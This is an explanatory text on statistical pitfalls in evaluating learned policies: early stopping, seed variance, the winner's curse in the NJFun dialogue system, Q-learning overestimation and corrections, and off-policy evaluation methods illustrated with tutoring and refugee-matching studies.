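Looking at the results before a trial ends adds chances of a false alarm. A team with 21 test callers and a p-value of 0.059 might be tempted to recruit a few more people and test again. If a team checks halfway and at the end, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the risk of a false alarm is about 8 per cent instead of 5. With five evenly spaced checks it is about 14 per cent. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of callers beforehand or by using a stricter threshold at each check, about 0.03 for two checks. Medical trials that may stop early allow for this when calculating the p-value.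 *Confidence intervals and point estimates for treatment effects in adaptive enrichment designs*, for instance, calculates the chance of a result more extreme than the observed one, given that the trial could stop at any stage.

### Comparing with an earlier group

All of these calculations treat the two groups as random draws from the same pool. NJFun's test callers came later than its training callers and were given different instructions. An interval does not account for these differences, and they do not shrink as the groups grow. With 10,000 callers in each period, the interval would be very narrow but could still be centred on the wrong value for the gain.

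The usual remedy is a *concurrent control*, in which the researchers recruit new people and randomly assign each of them to the old or the new policy over the same weeks. This needs more people than it may seem to. If individual callers vary as much as the reconstruction implies, splitting NJFun's 21 test callers between two policies would raise the standard error from 0.12 to about 0.20. Even 42 new callers, 21 for each policy, would leave it at 0.14, because the comparison could no longer use the 54 people from the training phase. Matching the original precision would take about 60 new callers.

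In a small trial, the randomised version gives a less precise estimate than the alternative but avoids the risk of bias. It seems preferable if anyone plans to act on the gain, because readers can see how wide an interval is but not how large a hidden bias is.

Scores on software benchmarks can change even when the questions stay the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran identical models on five computing clusters and found that scores on a 30-question maths test differed by up to 8 points. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2 to 17.7. They then used a single set-up to retest several models trained with reinforcement learning and the model from which those had started. The developers of the OpenRS family of models had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent on several tests. In the rerun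 on the 30-question test, one OpenRS model scored 28.9 and its starting model scored 28.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for the family as a whole.

Scoring rules can also change between papers. Agarwal and colleagues describe two game-playing algorithms, CURL and DER. CURL appeared to be ahead, but its published score came from taking the maximum over several evaluations. When they scored DER the same way, it came out far above CURL's published result. In both cases, the researchers discovered the problem only by running the baseline again.

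### One policy and the method that produced it

Chance affects the training phase as well as the choice of test users. If the NJFun team had repeated the training with another 54 callers and fresh random prompts, they would probably have derived a somewhat different policy from the new log, with a different realised value. The interval of −0.01 to 0.46 applies only to the policy they got. Testing that policy on 2,000 callers would measure its value very accurately, but it would still be only one example of what the training method produces.

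A company that wants to install this particular policy needs to test it on more callers, but a researcher who claims that the method improves telephone systems needs to test more policies, each learned from a new log.

In most later work, the training data come from a simulator or a fixed set of problems, and the randomness comes from the program. Researchers control it with a *seed*, a number that starts the random-number generator and so determines, for example, the initial settings and the order of the data. Published comparisons on 26 Atari games had mostly used three to five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on these games and found that a reliable median score would take 50 to 100 runs. When they compared one algorithm with a second set of its own runs, an apparent difference of 20 per cent was possible even with 100 runs in each set. Researchers use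 few runs because training takes so much computing. On the full version of the benchmark, five runs on each of more than 50 games take over 1,000 days of processor time.

A narrow interval around a method's average can hide this variation between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, about 30 per cent of one algorithm's runs failed. More runs would make the average more precise, but someone who trains once and deploys the result would face the same chance of failure. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest also reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

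For language models, *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the ordinary power calculation to seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, a researcher needs 16 runs of each method to establish a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. Few researchers can do that many runs, but the number needed depends heavily on the standard deviation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.4 to 0.6 points for scores averaged over six maths benchmarks. Its new training method beat the standard one by about 2 points on each of three seeds, at both model sizes. With so little variation, three seeds are reasonable evidence of a gain that large.

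*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows the risk of relying on one seed. It compares Cue-GRPO with the widely used GRPO on competition maths. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved 8.6 per cent of problems at the first attempt and GRPO solved 7.6 per cent. With two other seeds, Cue-GRPO fell behind, scoring 8.3 per cent to GRPO's 8.4 and 8.2 to GRPO's 8.7. Its lead in problems solved at least once in 256 attempts held for all three seeds, at 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points. Someone who read only the main experiment could not have told which of the two leads would hold with other seeds.

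A large test set can't make up for too few training runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) pools 21,342 answers from two seeds and obtains a p-value of 0.00027 for its new method, but cautions that two seeds can only hint at how much training runs vary. It says the tests for its single-run comparisons "compare specific checkpoints, not seed distributions", where a checkpoint is one saved copy of a trained model. The error bars of Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe specific models, because their seeds changed how a finished model sampled its answers, without retraining it.

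Each additional training run would need a new group of human callers to fill the log and another to test the policy. Three repetitions of NJFun at its original size would have required 225 people. This is probably the main reason trials with people tend to test a single learned policy.

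## Why the policy that looks best is overestimated

Singh and colleagues predicted the learned policy's average reward from the training log in two ways. The fitted MDP gave 0.534, and the 12 training calls in which every random choice matched the learned policy averaged 0.67. The paper reports both predictions in a different table from the test result and does not compare either with that result.

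| Policy and source of the figure | Average reward | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory policy, 311 training calls | 0.048 | 52.4% |
| Learned policy, predicted by the MDP | 0.534 | 76.7% |
| Learned policy, 12 matching training calls | 0.67 | 83.3% |
| Learned policy, 124 test calls | 0.274 | 63.7% |

The MDP's figure implies a gain of 0.486 over the exploratory policy, or 24 percentage points. The measured gain was 0.226, or 11 points, a little under half the implied gain.

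Twelve calls are too few for a precise prediction. Ten of them succeeded, and a 95 per cent interval for the completion rate runs from about 55 to 95 per cent, which includes the test result. The matching calls also over-represent calls that went smoothly, because every extra random choice halved the chance of a full match, and calls with trouble usually had more choices.

The MDP's prediction avoids these problems by using all 311 calls. But the algorithm used the same calls to choose the policy and to predict its reward, a weakness the matching calls share. An action gets into the learned policy partly because it is good and partly because the callers who happened to receive it did well.

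This also undermines the comparison with the five standard policies, which the team took from the literature or from designers' suggestions. The best of the five, which used open prompts and confirmed everything, completed 7 of its 11 matching calls in the training log. Its average reward was 0.27, compared with 0.67 for the learned policy. But in the test the learned policy also averaged 0.27. Eleven calls from a different group of people can't show that the two policies are equally good, but the learned policy's lead in the training log is clearly unreliable.

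### The highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose the railway line has two equally good prompts, each completing 70 per cent of calls. The designers estimate each prompt's completion rate from the log. Each estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low, independently of the other, so it is right on average. The designers pick the prompt with the higher estimate. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one estimate is 75 per cent, so the chosen prompt's estimate is 75 per cent. In the fourth, both estimates are 65 per cent. The chosen prompt's estimate therefore averages 72.5 per cent, although both prompts complete 70 per cent of calls.

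Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect one of its names; "winner's curse" is the older term, from auctions. The effect does not depend on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof. Let V be an option's estimate and μ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate w, and the option that is truly best b. Then V(w) is at least V(b), and μ(w) is at most μ(b), so:

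V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The log doesn't affect which option is truly best. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side therefore averages zero over many possible logs. The left-hand side must then average zero or more, which means the winner's estimate is too high on average.

The size of the excess depends on the number of options and the precision of the estimates. The table below shows the excess if the railway tries several equally good policies on 100 calls each. Each policy completes 70 per cent of calls in the long run, so each estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The excesses for 2 and 10 options come from Smith and Winkler's paper, part of which Ben-Haim reprints. The other two follow from Ben-Haim's formula for the distribution of the highest of n independent estimates.

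| Policies tried | Average excess, in standard errors | Average estimate for the apparent winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 77.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 84.9% |

The overestimate grows slowly once there are many policies to choose from. Going from 100 policies to 1,000 adds less to it than going from 2 to 10. Trying each policy on more calls reduces the overestimate.

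For 4.4 trillion independent policies, the excess would be about 7.3 standard errors. That figure doesn't apply to NJFun, because two policies that differ in a single state share nearly all of their estimates. Shared errors raise or lower all the options together, so they have less effect on which one looks best. If the two railway prompts always had the same error, the chosen estimate would be 75 half the time and 65 the other half, so the average excess would be zero.

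The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values spaced evenly apart. With no spacing, the highest estimate was too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The excess fell to 0.54 at a spacing of one standard error and 0.21 at a spacing of two. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives these last two figures, which replace the 0.22 and 0.05 that a faulty simulation produced in the original paper. The excess therefore persists even when one option is clearly better, since at a spacing of two standard errors the highest estimate picks out the truly best option 92 per cent of the time.

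An overestimated policy may still be the right one to install. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option. Suppose one policy would complete 70 per cent of calls and another 66 per cent, but the second is chosen because it has the higher estimate, 75 per cent. That estimate is 9 points too high, but the regret is only 4 points. If the policies are equally good, the regret is zero however large the overestimate. Berman and colleagues found that choosing the option with the highest estimate did well at limiting regret. The overestimate matters when someone uses the number itself, for instance to decide whether a new phone system is worth its cost.

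### The maximum at every state

At every state where there is a choice, the Q-value recursion in NJFun's algorithm takes the maximum over estimates with chance errors. The algorithm therefore repeats the selection at each of these states, although it does not compare whole policies one by one.

As an invented example, suppose a call passes through three states in a row. Each state offers two equally good actions, and each action's estimate from the log has an independent standard error of 0.2 on NJFun's reward scale. In the last state, the higher of the two Q-values is too high by an average of 0.56 × 0.2, or 0.11. The recursion adds this excess to both actions in the middle state, where taking the higher estimate adds another 0.11. By the first state the total is 0.34, equivalent to 17 percentage points of completion rate, even though the choice of actions makes no difference.

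In a real call, each action can lead to several next states. The recursion averages over their values, but this does not cancel the excess, because each value is too high on average. Discounting reduces the excess a little. A discount factor of 0.9 would lower the total in the example from 0.34 to 0.31, but NJFun used a factor of 1, so its errors were passed back in full.

Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, has the same problem. It skips the table of transition probabilities and adjusts its Q-values after every step, using the highest current estimate for the next state. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how an overestimate at one state raises the estimates for the states before it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the overestimation increased with the number of actions, so NJFun's limit of two actions per state probably helped. *Anti-Overestimation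 Dialogue Policy Learning for Task-Completion Dialogue System* (2022) aims to correct the overestimation in dialogue systems with the same kind of goal as NJFun.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives an extreme example, in which Q-learning was applied to roulette with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and walking away is worth nothing. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. With a different schedule for the size of the updates, the values were still above $9. Every bet led back to the same state, so the highest estimate kept feeding into the values of all the bets.

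van Hasselt's remedy separates the choice of an action from the estimate of its value. The algorithm keeps two tables of Q-values, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random. To update table A, it finds the action with the highest value in A for the next state, but takes that action's value from B. An action that looks good in A because of a lucky run has no particular reason to look good in B. In the simplest case, with one decision and separate data for the two tables, B's estimate for the chosen action is unbiased.

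But the chosen action may not be the best one, so on average this estimate is equal to or below the value of the best action. Double estimation replaces an upward bias with a possible downward one. In the roulette experiment, the downward bias was negligible, and the estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's did. In a second experiment, on a small grid with very noisy rewards, Double Q-learning found much better policies, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value than Q-learning's.

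The NJFun team could have used half of the training calls to choose actions and the other half to estimate their value. That would have left about 155 calls for each purpose, and eight states already had fewer than ten visits in the full log. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) also shows that splitting the log does not protect against errors built into the model.

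### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that does not require splitting the data. It combines each estimate with a *prior*, a statement of how good such options tend to be before anyone looks at the data. If both the prior and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is:

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

Here m is the average true value in the prior, τ is the standard deviation of true values around it, V is the option's estimated value and σ is the standard error of that estimate. The fraction, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the apparent advantage to keep. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate towards m.

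Suppose earlier phone lines suggest that policies of this kind complete 60 per cent of calls on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Policy X completed 18 of 24 calls, or 75 per cent, and policy Y completed 67 of 96, or about 70 per cent. The standard errors are about 10 points for X and 5 for Y. The formula gives:

X: 60 + [25 / (25 + 100)] × 15 = 63

Y: 60 + [25 / (25 + 25)] × 10 = 65

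X had the higher raw score, but Y has the higher corrected score because its score is based on more calls. If both estimates had been equally precise, the correction would have lowered them without changing their order.

Each option's corrected figure is its expected true value given the prior and the data. Because the data already determine which option has the highest corrected figure, selecting that option introduces no new bias.

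The guarantee depends on the prior. If the railway's policies really average 50 per cent, a prior centred on 60 per cent leaves the winner's estimate too high. In a common variant called empirical Bayes, analysts estimate the prior's mean and spread from the options themselves. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) tested this approach in simulations based on American data about which neighbourhoods offer children the best economic prospects. The usual empirical Bayes method reduced the bias for the top neighbourhoods but did not eliminate it. The method assumes that true effects are normally distributed, and in general it fully corrects the curse only if they are.

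### Conditioning on the win

Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that needs no prior. It starts from the fact that the winner's estimate is already known to be the highest when it is reported.

Suppose two policies have independent estimates with a standard error of 5 points each, and the winner's estimate is 80 per cent. If the runner-up scored 78, the winner's estimate must have been above 78, or the designers would have been reporting the other policy. Before the selection, the possible estimates for the winner followed a normal distribution around its true value. Given the win, only the part above 78 remains. The method finds the true value for which 80 would be the median of that remaining part. The following figures come from applying this rule:

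| Runner-up's estimate | Winner's estimate | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 79.8% |
| 75% | 80% | 78.4% |
| 78% | 80% | 72.7% |

The correction is close to zero when the winner leads by a wide margin and large when the lead is narrow. A large correction can put the winner below the runner-up's uncorrected score, as in the last row. Even then, the designers shouldn't necessarily switch to the runner-up, because its estimate is uncertain too. Given which policy won, the corrected score is as likely to be too high as too low.

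Andrews and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals this way. They applied the method to an experiment on how offers to match donations affect charitable giving. Their corrected estimates for the best-performing offer were below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval.

The method assumes that, before selection, each estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, with known or well-estimated standard errors and correlations. The analyst must also know the rule that selected the winner, so a designer who looked at several scores and chose by instinct could use the method only after writing down that instinct as a rule.

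When the top options are nearly tied, the conditional intervals can be very wide. Andrews and colleagues offer a hybrid that limits their width, but its guarantee holds only on average over the options that might have won. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) argues that the hybrid never quite matches the ordinary interval, even when one option is far ahead. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add some randomness to the selection and report shorter intervals than existing methods give.

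No correction is best in every case. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimate worked best when the options differed widely. Cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting, was the least biased method when they were similar. Corrections also tend to make estimates more variable, so a designer who removes the bias may no longer be able to tell whether the new policy beats the old one.

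### How much of NJFun's shortfall this explains

NJFun had a small log and a very large set of policies, which make a winner's curse likely, and the predicted gain was too high, as expected. The measured gain was 47 per cent of the predicted gain, but the team could not have known to shrink the prediction by that much before the test.

Singh and colleagues drew 1,000 policies at random and compared each one's MDP value with its average reward in the training calls that matched it. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.95 and an intercept of 0.07, close to the slope of 1 and intercept of 0 that a perfect model would give. The MDP therefore did not generally overestimate the value of randomly drawn policies. This result is compatible with this explanation, because the theory predicts an overestimate for the learned policy, which was chosen for having the highest MDP value.

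The check also compared two numbers from the same log. If the callers who heard a certain prompt happened to do well, both the MDP value and the matching average would be too high, and the agreement between them would look better than it was. If the averages came from new calls instead, chance errors in the MDP values would flatten the line. Its slope would estimate the fraction of a predicted difference that remains in new calls, as the shrinkage formula does.

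The shortfall may have other explanations. The rough interval for the learned policy's realised value, 0.07 to 0.48, allows a shortfall anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.46, even before counting the uncertainty in the MDP's prediction. A shortfall near 0.05 would need little explanation. The test had no control group, so harder callers may also have contributed. The MDP's simplified state could have biased the prediction in either direction, even with unlimited training calls.

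Andrews and colleagues suggest comparing a corrected estimate with later results to see whether the winner's curse alone could explain disappointing results. For NJFun, this would require the original call logs and a way to calculate how errors are related across policies that share states.

The team could more simply have set aside some of the training calls before learning the policy, then looked for matching calls among them. Those callers would have come from the training population, so a change of callers could not have explained a low average. But only 12 of the 311 training calls matched the learned policy, so setting aside a third of the log would probably have left about four matching calls, far too few to distinguish a completion rate of 77 per cent from one of 64.

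## Estimating the gain from logged data

Recruiting new callers for every promising policy is slow and expensive, so researchers often use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's average reward from a log that a different policy produced. In the railway sum, it estimates A, the average reward the learned policy would earn with the training population. Even a perfect estimate of A would not account for any change in the users. A is also hard to estimate accurately, because a log records only what happened after the action the system took.

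### Calls that match a policy

NJFun's random prompts allow the simplest kind of estimate. If every random choice in a training call happened to agree with some policy, the call went just as it would have gone under that policy, so it counts as a trial of it. A call with five random choices agrees with one in 32 of the 4.4 trillion policies, so it is a trial of a great many policies at once. Singh and colleagues used matching calls to compare the learned policy with the five standard ones:

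| Policy | Matching calls | Average reward in those calls | MDP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 12 | 0.67 | 0.534 |
| Open prompts, always confirm | 11 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Mixed initiative | 13 | −0.08 | 0.063 |
| Direct prompts, never confirm | 11 | −0.08 | 0.085 |
| Open prompts, never confirm | 15 | −0.20 | 0.064 |
| Direct prompts, always confirm | 5 | −0.60 | 0.006 |

The standard policies were not derived from this log, so chance is as likely to have lowered their figures as raised them. The figures are still noisy. The −0.60 in the last row comes from one success in five calls, whereas the MDP's predicted completion rate for that policy was about half.

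The learned policy's 0.67, by contrast, is subject to the winner's curse. Some of the 4.4 trillion policies almost certainly matched only completed calls, so this method would have given them a perfect score of 1. Singh and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 for the learned policy's lead over two of the standard policies, 0.06 for two others and 0.30 for the closest rival. Those tests assume that the team chose the learned policy before seeing the data.

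Singh and colleagues call the average over matching calls unbiased, but the excess of smooth calls among the matches can distort it even for a fixed policy. A call with k two-way choices has a 1 in 2^k chance of matching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the railway's callers have easy calls with two random choices and half have difficult calls with four. A new policy would complete 90 per cent of the easy calls and 40 per cent of the difficult ones, or 65 per cent overall. In a log of 320 calls, about 40 easy calls and 10 difficult ones would match it. Of these, 36 and 4 would succeed, which gives an average of 80 per cent. The remedy is to count each matching call 2^k times:

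(4 × 36 + 16 × 4) / (4 × 40 + 16 × 10) = 208 / 320 = 65%

When the team checked the MDP against 1,000 random policies, the correlation between MDP value and matching average was 0.31. It rose to 0.39 for the 868 policies with more than five matching calls and to 0.50 for the 369 with more than ten. This rise would be expected if noise in the averages was hiding a real relationship. The reported significance level, well below 0.01, overstates the evidence because the 1,000 policies share the same 311 calls and are far from independent.

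The lines fitted to these three groups had intercepts between 0.07 and 0.11, so the matching averages tended to be slightly higher than the MDP values. This would happen if short, easy calls were overrepresented among the matches. For all five standard policies, the matching average was lower than the MDP value, but each average came from very few calls.

### Weights, models and a combination of the two

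Counting a call 2^k times is a special case of *importance weighting*, also known as inverse probability weighting. It weights each logged reward by the chance that the new policy would take the logged action, divided by the chance that the logging policy took it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare this method with two others for systems that make one decision per user, such as which advertisement to show. For a new policy that always picks the same action in a given state, the three estimates are:

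Importance weighting: (1/n) Σ w × r

Model-based: (1/n) Σ r̂(s, new action)

Doubly robust: (1/n) Σ [ r̂(s, new action) + w × (r − r̂(s, logged action)) ]

Here n is the number of logged calls, r is the logged reward and r̂ is a model's prediction of the reward for a state and action. The weight w is 1/μ if the new policy would choose the logged action and 0 otherwise, where μ is the probability that the logging policy took that action. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the calls where the new policy would choose the logged action.

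Suppose a railway log contains 100 calls on quiet lines and 100 on noisy ones. On both kinds of line, the logging policy moved on 80 per cent of the time and asked for confirmation the other 20 per cent. The new policy would move on when the line is quiet and ask when it is noisy. A model trained on earlier calls predicts the reward correctly on quiet lines but overestimates the reward for asking on noisy ones by 10 points.

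| Line | New policy | Matching calls | Completed | Weight | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Move on | 80 | 72 (90%) | 1.25 | 90% |
| Noisy | Ask | 20 | 14 (70%) | 5 | 80% |

Importance weighting gives (1.25 × 72 + 5 × 14) / 200, or 80 per cent. The model's estimate is the average of 90 and 80, or 85 per cent. The doubly robust estimate corrects the model's figure for its error on the 20 matching noisy calls, where it predicted 16 completed calls and there were 14. The correction is 5 × (−2) / 200, or −5 points, so the doubly robust estimate is 80 per cent.

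Dudík and colleagues derive the bias and variance of all three estimates. Let Δ be the model's error for the new policy's action, μ the true probability that the logging policy chose that action, and μ̂ the probability the analyst assumes. The bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average of (1 − μ/μ̂) × Δ. The estimate is called doubly robust because this bias disappears if either the model or the assumed probabilities are right. If the true probabilities were only 90 per cent of the assumed ones, importance weighting would be 8 points too low in the railway example, while the doubly robust estimate would be only half a point too high. The model-based estimate doesn't use these probabilities and is off by the average of Δ, here 5 points.

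If the probabilities are right, the variance that one logged call contributes to the doubly robust estimate is:

Var(q) + E[σ²/μ] + E[(1/μ − 1) × Δ²]

In this formula q is the true expected reward of the new policy's action and σ² is the variance of the reward around it. Importance weighting is the same estimate with a model that always predicts zero, so its Δ is as large as the reward itself. Taking 90 and 70 per cent as the true completion rates, the example works out as follows:

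| Method | Estimate | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 80% | None | 9.1 points |
| Model-based | 85% | +5 points | 0.4 points |
| Doubly robust | 80% | None | 5.5 points |

The only estimate that is wrong on average also has by far the smallest standard error. A better model would hardly help the doubly robust estimate, because even perfect predictions would leave a standard error of 5.4 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 people on noisy lines who heard the question. A common refinement of importance weighting, which divides the total weighted reward by the sum of the weights instead of by n, also reduces its standard error to about 5.5 points here. Testing the new policy directly on 200 new callers would give a standard error of 2.8 points.

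These estimates assume that the logging policy sometimes took the action being evaluated. If it never asked for confirmation on noisy lines, the log has no such calls to reweight. In a conversation with several decisions, the weights also multiply. If the logging policy chose at random between two actions at each of ten decisions, a single call can have a weight of 1,024, and a few such calls can dominate the estimate. This is the main reason researchers use models for longer interactions.

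### An interval for a tutoring policy

A model-based prediction can at least come with a confidence interval. In *Estimating the Reliability of MDP Policies*, Tetreault, Bohus and Litman (2007) studied 100 dialogues between a spoken tutoring system and 20 students, who each worked through five problems. The policy chose whether to ask a short question, ask a complex question, ask both, or give a hint. Each dialogue received a reward of +100 if the student was among the ten who learned most between a pre-test and a post-test, and −100 otherwise.

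Their method accounts for the number of observations behind each transition probability. If an action led to three different states 3, 2 and 5 times, the estimated probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Counts of 300, 200 and 500 give the same estimates with much more certainty. The method represents this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. The probability estimated at 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.15 with ten observations and about 0.016 with 1,000. After computing the best policy from the original counts, Tetreault and colleagues drew 1,000 alternative sets of transition probabilities and calculated the policy's value under each. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of these values.

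They did this for five versions of the state:

| Information in the state | Predicted value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the last answer | 6.15 | 0.21 to 23.73 |
| Correctness and certainty | 31.92 | −5.31 to 60.48 |
| The same, plus percentage correct so far | 28.50 | −5.89 to 57.82 |
| The same, plus frustration | 32.99 | −4.12 to 61.30 |
| The same, plus whether a concept is repeated | 42.56 | 28.37 to 59.29 |

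Adding certainty to the state raises the predicted reward about fivefold, from 6.15 to 31.92. But the interval runs from −5.31 to 60.48, so the policy might do worse than no change, and Tetreault and colleagues advise designers to avoid such a model. They prefer the version that records whether a concept is repeated, the only one whose interval lay entirely above that of the simplest version.

These intervals reflect how limited the data are, but they do not correct for selection. Suppose that in one state a hint led to a good outcome 7 times out of 10, although its true rate is 5 out of 10. The policy will probably choose the hint because of those extra successes. The 1,000 draws then scatter around 7 out of 10, since they are based on the same counts. The interval is therefore centred too high, although its width is about right. Picking the state description with the highest predicted value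 adds further selection bias.

The interval's width is also questionable. Each student has the same reward in all five dialogues, so there are only 20 independent outcomes, but the method treats roughly 5,000 turns as separate evidence. In the formula as Tetreault and colleagues write it, a transition that never occurred in the log has zero probability in every draw. An action tried once in some state therefore leads to the same next state in all 1,000 draws, as if its effect were certain. Richer state descriptions produce more of these rarely tried actions, so a narrow interval for a rich model does not necessarily mean that the estimate is reliable.

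### A simulation with no possible gain

Model-based evaluation is also standard well outside dialogue research. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the estimated improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts, and the researchers read the 111 papers it flagged. Of the 55 that qualified, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used the same model to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Nine gave a confidence interval for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. The search targeted papers whose abstracts reported a gain, so the proportions may differ in the field as a whole.

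Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement in the United States to see how far such estimates can go wrong. Resettlement agencies assign refugees to locations with limited capacity and often record whether each refugee has a job after 90 days. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and co-authors had proposed an algorithm that predicts each person's chance of employment in every location and then finds the assignment with the most predicted jobs.

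In the simulation, a person's chance of employment is the sum of a personal part and a location part, so each location adds the same amount to everyone's chance. Suppose Amal's part is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.2, while one city contributes 0.3 and the other 0.1. Sending Amal to the first city and Ben to the second gives them chances of 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping them gives 0.5 each. The expected number of people employed is 1 either way. With any number of people, changing who goes where leaves the expected total the same, as long as every slot is filled.

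Bastani and colleagues trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees and assigned 1,000 new ones to 43 locations, repeating the evaluation 250 times. With gradient boosting, the kind of model used in 2018, the model-based estimate showed a false gain of around 60 per cent over the observed employment rate. At a starting rate of 34 per cent, that would mean a rise to about 54 per cent. Two other kinds of model gave smaller false gains, but had larger errors than gradient boosting in some other versions of the simulation. Importance weighting was right on average, but its estimates varied so much that an analyst with only one of them could not have detected the error in the model-based estimate.

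### Accurate models, random assignment and sample splitting

The bias of a model-based estimate is the model's average error over the actions the new policy takes, but an accuracy test measures errors over the actions in the log. A policy optimised for high predicted reward will tend to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates, even if those actions are too rare in the log to affect the accuracy score.

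One defence is *sample splitting*, which means learning the policy from one part of the log and evaluating it on another. This works for importance weighting and doubly robust estimates because the policy is fixed before the analyst uses the evaluation data. For a model-based estimate, training a second model on the second part keeps the first model's chance errors out of the estimate, but the estimate will still be wrong if both models make the same systematic mistake.

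Bastani and colleagues construct two examples of this. In the first, a treatment can have any strength from 0 to 1. Its benefit rises steadily until the strength reaches, say, 0.99, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst with unlimited data from random assignment fits a straight line. The line is very accurate, with a typical error of about 6 per cent of the peak benefit, because it is wrong only in the last hundredth of the range. But it slopes upwards throughout, so the policy picks full strength, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 per cent of the peak and the real benefit is zero. Any other sample of this size would produce the same line.

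In the second example, the model can represent the truth exactly, unlike the straight line in the first. There are two cities, and a person's outcome is b × x in both, where x is a personal characteristic that averages zero. Nearly everyone in the log went to city B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x has a general effect or one specific to B. The analyst uses ridge regression, a standard technique that keeps coefficients small to prevent overfitting. It attributes half the effect to each explanation, so the estimated slope is b in city B but only b/2 in city A.

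If b = 1, someone with x = −1 would have an outcome of −1 in either city, but the model predicts −0.5 in city A. The policy therefore sends everyone with a negative x to city A, for an estimated average gain of about 0.2 × b, when the true gain is zero. The model is accurate for the people in the log, almost all of whom went to city B. A second model trained on separate data splits the effect in the same way and gives the same estimate.

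These constructions are extreme, and the second requires the share of people sent to city A to shrink as the log grows. They show that the safeguards can fail together, but not how often this happens in practice. The refugee simulation does not show how often either, because its evaluation models used the original training data or resampled copies of it. With resampled copies, the false gain shrank but stayed large for gradient boosting, did not shrink for a penalised regression, and mostly disappeared for a type of random forest.

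### Model-free estimates for refugee matching

Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism with the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. The answer came from Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. Several of them had worked on the 2018 algorithm, so they were re-testing their own method. They argue that the agency's past assignments were close to random, which makes importance weighting possible. For the original data, in which 33.7 per cent of refugees had found work, they report these gains:

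| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, as in 2018 | 13.2 | None given |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with a separate matching rate for each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten versions, with newer data, a different kind of model, refugees assigned one case at a time as they arrived, and small locations pooled together. The importance-weighted gain was positive in all ten, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but its interval included zero in four. It was larger than the model-based gain in six, so the model was not consistently too optimistic. The last method in the table gave an interval above zero in all ten versions.

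They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The evidence that matching helps is fairly good, but the evidence for the size of the gain is much weaker. The importance-weighted interval for the original data includes a gain of 5 points. If that were the true gain, the model would have overestimated it by more than half. The ten versions are also not ten independent confirmations, because they reuse two overlapping sets of refugees.

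The intervals may also be too narrow, because the algorithm assigns whole families but the variance formula treats each person as assigned separately. The formula also treats this group of refugees as fixed, so the intervals don't cover differences between them and later arrivals. Every estimate assumes that one person's placement doesn't affect another's chance of a job. If the algorithm sent many people with the same skills to one city, they might compete for the same vacancies, and that competition wouldn't show up in logged assignments that had spread such people across cities.

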